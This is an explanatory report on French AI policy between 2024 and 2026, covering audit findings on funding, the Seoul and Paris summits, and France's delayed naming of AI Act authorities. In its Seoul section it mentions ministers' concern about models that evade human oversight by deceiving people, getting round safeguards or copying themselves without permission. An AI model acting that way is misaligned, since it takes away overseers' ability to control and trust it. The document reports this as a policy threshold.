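For universities, she cited the nine centres and their 400 million euros, which would pay for new research chairs and attract talent to France. The sum appears to have two parts. *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, lists 360 million for the centres and a separate 40 million for chairs. Only the funding for chairs was new in May 2024. By June 2025 the state had committed all the money for the centres and paid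 out 61 million of it. It had committed nothing for the chairs, which it put off to the next phase of the national strategy.

For adult training, Ferrari cited the 200 million euros of "Compétences et métiers d'avenir", a state programme that pays for courses in growing occupations. This was also an existing scheme, begun at the end of 2021. The French government had said a week earlier that 14 AI projects would receive 87 million euros. Thirteen months later, the Cour des comptes found commitments of 89 million. On these figures, commitments barely increased in the year after her answer, and more than half of the programme's AI budget remained uncommitted. She added that business organisations were working on courses with government officials and praised private schools that had taken up the subject, but gave no targets for either.

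She ended by saying she wanted to start a discussion with local authorities about AI training for the *conseillers numériques*, who help the public with digital tasks. This was the measure closest to her own responsibilities but the least developed, with no budget or date. It was still a sensible idea, because these advisers already meet people who will never apply for a university course. In February 2025 a committee of ministers planned to use the advisers to help reach two million people through AI cafés. Ferrari had left the post by then, and it is hard to say whether her suggestion had any influence.

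### Trust and use in businesses

Ferrari argued more broadly for training and public information on 5 June, when she opened the Adopt AI summit in Paris, organised by the consultancy Artefact. In the English text, Artefact's *Key learnings from the introduction words of Marina Ferrari* (2024), she said that AI would not spread widely unless citizens were convinced it benefited them. She said the state had to protect them against harmful uses, but she believed trust would also come from seeing what AI could do in daily life, such as translating instantly and making digital services easier to access for people who have difficulty using them. She also expected AI to speed up the discovery of medicines, save energy and improve public services.

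The commission had reasoned much the same way, warning of "mass rejection" if citizens and workers gained no power from the technology. It cited a survey in which 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development. Ferrari's version is more comfortable for an audience of companies. Useful translation may well persuade someone to try AI, but it does not reassure a person whose job application a program has rejected. That person needs protection, and Ferrari did not describe any in this short speech.

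She had said even less about AI in March, when she presented France's plan for the EU's digital decade. The Direction générale des Entreprises mentioned AI once in its press release, in a promise to help businesses adopt it along with data management and cloud computing. It acknowledged that French companies, especially small ones, were slightly behind in going digital. The government later returned to the problem with *Osez l’IA*, a plan that appoints local "AI ambassadors" to show companies what they could use the technology for.

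### What became of the recommendations

A third phase of the national strategy began in February 2025 under a new prime minister, François Bayrou, and is set out in the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l’IA* (2025). The government had found 35 sites for data centres, which could be connected to electricity from 2027. A new public supercomputer, Alice Recoque, would have the power of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A year earlier, Mensch had put Mistral's own stock of these chips at about 1,500. Secondary pupils would get a short online course in AI from September 2025.

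The table follows nine of the commission's proposals. Amounts are in euros.

| Proposed in March 2024 | Announced in 2024 | Position since |
|---|---|---|
| "France & AI" fund, 10 billion | Fund of unstated size, one quarter public | Not among the four priorities set in February 2025 |
| Public debates and AI cafés, 10 million | 10 million for the Conseil national du numérique | Target of two million people by the end of 2027 |
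| AI in higher education and schools, 1.2 billion | Nine clusters, 360 million | Clusters funded late; wider reform of courses still to come, according to the Cour des comptes |
| Continuing training, 200 million | 87 million from an existing programme | 89 million committed by June 2025 |
| Guarantees and a tax credit for computing power | Call for projects on cloud services | 35 data centre sites, faster permits, a new supercomputer |
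| Easier access to health and cultural data | Seven more projects for shared AI resources | Auditors still asking for better access in November 2025 |
| Adoption of AI by businesses, 2.6 billion | Call for projects on generative AI | *Osez l'IA* plan |
| Evaluation of AI systems, 15 million | Programme to evaluate advanced AI | National institute since January 2025 |
| World AI Organization | Governance among Macron's five priorities | Partnership of more than 40 countries through the OECD |

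The government did most where it could attract private investors. It also planned to exempt data centres from the national procedure for public debate on large projects. This would give people less say over data centres built near them, which fits badly with Ferrari's argument about trust and with the AI cafés, where people could discuss AI in general.

Public money was much scarcer than the commission had hoped. According to the Cour des comptes, the state programmed 1.1 billion euros for the second phase of the strategy, from 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced. It had spent only 35% of this by the end of June 2025. A broader count that includes AI projects in other parts of France 2030 comes to 3.4 billion by the end of 2024, still well below the commission's 5 billion a year. The auditors blame slow procedures and the habit of waiting for events such as VivaTech to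 confirm decisions. Three years passed between the first announcement of the clusters and the first commitment of money to them.

The auditors were more positive about research. They credited the strategy with helping to organise French AI research, and noted that France had risen from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index, an international ranking. They dated the rise to September 2025, but the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle was already citing fifth place in February 2025. The clusters are unlikely to explain the rise, because the state first committed money to them only in November 2024. Earlier funding and the success of companies like Mistral are more likely causes.

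Public services fell furthest short of the commission's proposals. The commission had wanted 9.5 billion euros, over a third of its proposed budget, for AI in administration, health and schools. The Cour des comptes called the results in public administration very disappointing. In February 2025 the government set a goal of giving every ministry a generative AI tool within twelve months. Two months after that deadline, in a report for three state inspectorates, Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026) estimated that up to 40% of public employees might be using AI on their own initiative, outside any rules.

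Deputies have since used the audit against the government. Valentin's written question *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* contrasts the audit's findings with official claims that France is a leading AI power and with the 109 billion euros of investment announced around the Paris summit of February 2025. The investment figure and the audit's findings are not quite comparable, because most of the 109 billion was private money and the auditors were examining state spending.

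The minister now responsible for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, defended the government's policy before the Senate's economic affairs committee on 4 November 2026. Molierac (2026), in *Souveraineté et emplois*, describes AI as disrupting jobs, competitiveness and digital security. Le Hénanff argued for a French "third way" that would avoid dependence on American and Chinese models, according to Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026). She wanted the state to favour European suppliers when it buys technology. The commission had also wanted to promote European products, but it had called self-sufficiency an illusion and advised France to use good AI systems "wherever they come from" while it built its own. Buying European needs no new fund because it redirects money the state would spend anyway. Its drawbacks will depend on how well French and European models keep up with the best American and Chinese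 ones.

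## The Seoul summit, the caretaker government and the AI Act's entry into force, May to September 2024

On 21 May 2024, the day ministers in Brussels adopted the AI Act, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met by video for the AI Seoul Summit. South Korea and Britain hosted it as the follow-up to the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain the previous November. Digital ministers met in person in Seoul the next day. Attendance and news coverage were lower than at Bletchley, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. But France had work to do as host of the next summit under the texts it signed in Seoul.

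### What France signed in Seoul

In the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), leaders at the AI Seoul Summit treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals. They called for compatible AI rules across countries and supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States already had such institutes, and Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced theirs, but France had none. The declaration also covered "other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies", so France could sign it without promising to found an institute.

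A statement of intent annexed to the declaration expressed an ambition to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. Its members might share information about what models can do and where they fail, monitor harmful incidents, and build tests together. The wording is loose, since it lists steps that cooperation "may include" and applies several of them only "where appropriate". CSIS still considered the network important because it turned a British and American idea into cooperation among many governments.

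In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), 27 countries, including France, and the EU agreed to help identify thresholds at which the risks from an advanced model would be severe unless reduced. The ministers said such risks could arise, for example, if a model gave meaningful help to people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. China attended but did not sign.

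These thresholds would be based on a model's capabilities, while the one in the AI Act depends on the amount of computation used in training. Computation is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger. Testing capabilities measures danger more directly, though somebody has to design the tests and decide what result is too dangerous. France had reason to like this approach, since it had complained all winter that the act's threshold was too low.

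In the statement, the ministers also took catastrophic risk more seriously than the French AI commission had in March. They were concerned with what later models might do and wanted governments to prepare for it.

Sixteen AI companies made separate promises in Seoul. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, those that had not yet published safety frameworks would do so before the French summit. The frameworks would explain how the companies would measure the risks of their most advanced models.

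### Who represented France

Macron joined the summit by video link from Paris, according to the news video service Tegna. The Italian government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also lists France's leader among the participants in the leaders' session. The same day, Macron held round tables at the Élysée with figures including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Yann LeCun of Meta, and made his announcements on AI spending and training.

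It is unclear who represented France at the ministers' meeting on 22 May. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, includes France and Mistral but no individuals' names. An account by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications confirms that France attended the ministers' sessions but does not name its representative. There is no evidence that Ferrari went, although she was the obvious member of the government to send. VivaTech opened in Paris that day, which would have been a good reason for her to stay in France.

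### From "safety" to "action"

Both Seoul texts call the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of its five topics. CSIS expected safety to be a small part of the discussion on governance, based on Macron's talk of an AI "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance.

The French administration kept using the old name for a while. The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* (2024) still calls the event the "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle", or AI safety summit. The order lends an official, Vincent Divry, part-time to the summit's general secretariat as its budget adviser. The head of the ministry's financial control service signed it on Le Maire's behalf. The summit therefore had a secretariat by July, and even this small administrative step within Ferrari's own ministry did not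 need her signature.

Anne Bouverot, who had co-chaired the AI commission, was Macron's special envoy for the summit. The preparations were therefore under the President, as were most of the important decisions on AI. More than 800 people from governments, companies, research and civil society joined contact groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). This work continued through the months when France had no fully functioning government.

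The summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Its five themes were AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. CSIS had been right that safety would be less prominent, and it now came mainly under "trust". In the final statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), participants praised the work of Bletchley and Seoul and said that the benefits of AI depended on "advancing Trust and Safety". None of the five themes dealt specifically with the thresholds ministers had discussed in Seoul.

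The French government launched its own institute, the national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA), on 31 January 2025. INESIA brings together existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal status. This arrangement gave France a counterpart to the foreign institutes quickly and at little cost, but the experts involved also have other work.

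### Dissolution and caretaker government

On 9 June 2024, four days after Ferrari spoke at the Adopt AI summit, Macron dissolved the National Assembly. The far-right Rassemblement national had just won the European elections in France. No party or alliance won a majority in the legislative elections of 30 June and 7 July. Ferrari won back her old seat in Savoie. Macron accepted the Attal government's resignation on 16 July, but its members stayed on as caretakers until Michel Barnier's government replaced them on 21 September.

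A French government that has resigned may handle only *affaires courantes*, or current business. The rule comes mainly from the case law of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, which applied it in a 1952 ruling. Ministers may carry out routine administration and act on urgent matters, but they should not make new political choices, and a court can annul a decision that exceeds these limits. As a caretaker, Ferrari could still sign ordinary documents and follow European negotiations on lines the government had already agreed. She could hardly begin a reform or prepare a contested bill for parliament. The order lending Divry to the summit secretariat, signed two days after the resignation, is an example of what was still allowed.

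The EU published the AI Act on 12 July, four days before the French government resigned, and the act entered into force on 1 August. As an EU regulation, it needed no French law or signature, so Ferrari had no decision to take or announce that day. Companies did not have to change anything yet, because the first prohibitions would apply only in February 2025. The date mattered to the French government mainly because it now had a year to decide who would enforce the act.

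### Who enforces the act in France

Each EU country has to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale or in use and can act against those that break the rules. The country also needs a notifying authority to approve and monitor the organisations that certify high-risk systems. The deadline for both was 2 August 2025. The AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models, so the choice of French authorities mostly affects the systems people come across in daily life, such as programs that sort job applications.

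France missed the deadline, and the government published a draft plan five weeks later, on 9 September 2025. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis from early 2026, counts seventeen authorities in it. The data protection authority, the CNIL, would be responsible for fifteen types of AI use, the most of any authority. The DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for consumer protection and fraud control, would have fourteen, and the media regulator Arcom seven. The DGE would coordinate strategy and the DGCCRF day-to-day work. ANSSI and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital platforms, would give them all technical help.

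The DGCCRF and DGE's *Autorités françaises pour l'AI Act* (2025), a chart of the plan, outlines who would supervise what. The CNIL would supervise AI in recruitment, policing, border control and schools, but the DGCCRF would cover vocational training. The banking supervisor, ACPR, would check the systems that financial institutions use for services such as credit. The highest courts would supervise AI used in the courts, presumably to protect judicial independence.

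The plan's main advantage is that most companies would deal with a regulator they already know. A bank, for instance, would not have to explain its business to a new AI agency. But a company that sells the same software to schools and training centres would have two regulators, which might interpret the law differently. The plan also only partly answers the fear the CSNP had heard in early 2024 that the CNIL would become too powerful. The CNIL would be one of seventeen regulators, but it would oversee many of the most sensitive uses.

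Parliament had to approve the arrangement. The government first included it in a bill adapting French law to various EU rules, then removed the part on AI authorities before submitting the bill in November 2025. By January 2026, France had still not formally named its authorities. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) records one exception, its own designation in 2025 as an authority for the protection of fundamental rights, which gives it a role in raising concerns about high-risk systems and checking them. The CNIL expected to gain more powers in 2026.

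actuEL Direction juridique's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* reported on 3 December 2026 that the government had just submitted another bill of this kind to parliament, which had not yet adopted the previous one. The new bill's 52 articles cover the AI Act, foreign investment, environmental crime and other subjects. On this evidence, the full system was still not in place sixteen months after the deadline.

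The caretaker government accounts for little of this delay. France had a year to name its authorities, and the caretaker government was in office for about seven weeks of it, during which civil servants could still have worked on the plan. Later governments had more time and full powers, though they too depended on an Assembly without a majority. The delay has had limited consequences so far because the most demanding rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply. But the prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and they are of limited use to people who cannot tell which authority should enforce them.

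### Later deadlines

France kept pressing for changes in how the EU applied the act. In a document of 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to revise the threshold for models with systemic risk by August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). It also wanted a "legislative pause", during which the Commission would write guidelines and finish a code of practice for model developers. The culture and economy ministries still disagreed about copyright, so the government asked cautiously for a balance between authors' rights and trade secrets.

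The pause ended on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed to amend the act through its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before most of the rules on high-risk systems would have applied.

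European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Part of the act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for AI generators already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
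| New prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |
| A national "sandbox", where companies can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety rules | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Without these standards, a small company would have had to work out what the law's general requirements meant in practice. Another reason was that member states, including France, had been slow to set up national authorities.

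The new prohibitions cover AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. France's SREN law already punishes people who publish such images, and the European ban adds a way to act against the tools used to make them.

The French Senate's European affairs committee was fairly critical of the omnibus. In its draft resolution, *Proposition de résolution européenne*, Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) accepted the delay for high-risk systems because fixed dates help companies plan. But they regretted the postponement of marks on AI content and complained that the EU had negotiated too fast and without an impact assessment, which risked letting the industry dictate the rules. They also objected to giving the AI Office exclusive control over certain systems built on general-purpose models, since national authorities could not step in even if the Office chose not to act.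 The concern is reasonable, but it would carry more weight if France had named its own authorities.

### Clara Chappaz and the new title

Clara Chappaz succeeded Ferrari on 21 September 2024 as secretary of state for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, the first holder of the post with AI in her title. She reported to the minister for higher education and research instead of the economy minister. Chappaz had run La French Tech, the government's start-up agency, for three years, and had earlier been chief business officer of Vestiaire Collective, a website for second-hand luxury clothing. In *France appoints first AI minister amid political unrest*, Davies saw the title as a sign of France's ambition to lead in AI, and described a start-up sector that had waited since June to learn who its minister would be.

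Latombe was less impressed, and pointed out in his written question of 8 October that the digital post now came last in the government's order of precedence. He thought the move to the research ministry had drastically reduced what its holder could do. The new title also worried him, because AI is only one part of digital policy and the government seemed to be favouring it over the rest, including cybersecurity. He asked how Chappaz would manage the AI Act, the EU's platform and cybersecurity laws, the SREN law and online harassment all at once, and with what resources. He wanted the government to say so clearly if it meant to scatter these subjects among several ministries.

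The government replied five months later, on 11 March 2025. By then, Chappaz had risen to minister delegate under François Bayrou and returned to the economy ministry. The government listed among her responsibilities all the laws Latombe had mentioned, as well as digital inclusion, and said that working from there would help her coordinate with other ministries. It did not say what staff or money she would have. AI has stayed in the title since then, and Anne Le Hénanff now holds the post, also as a minister delegate.
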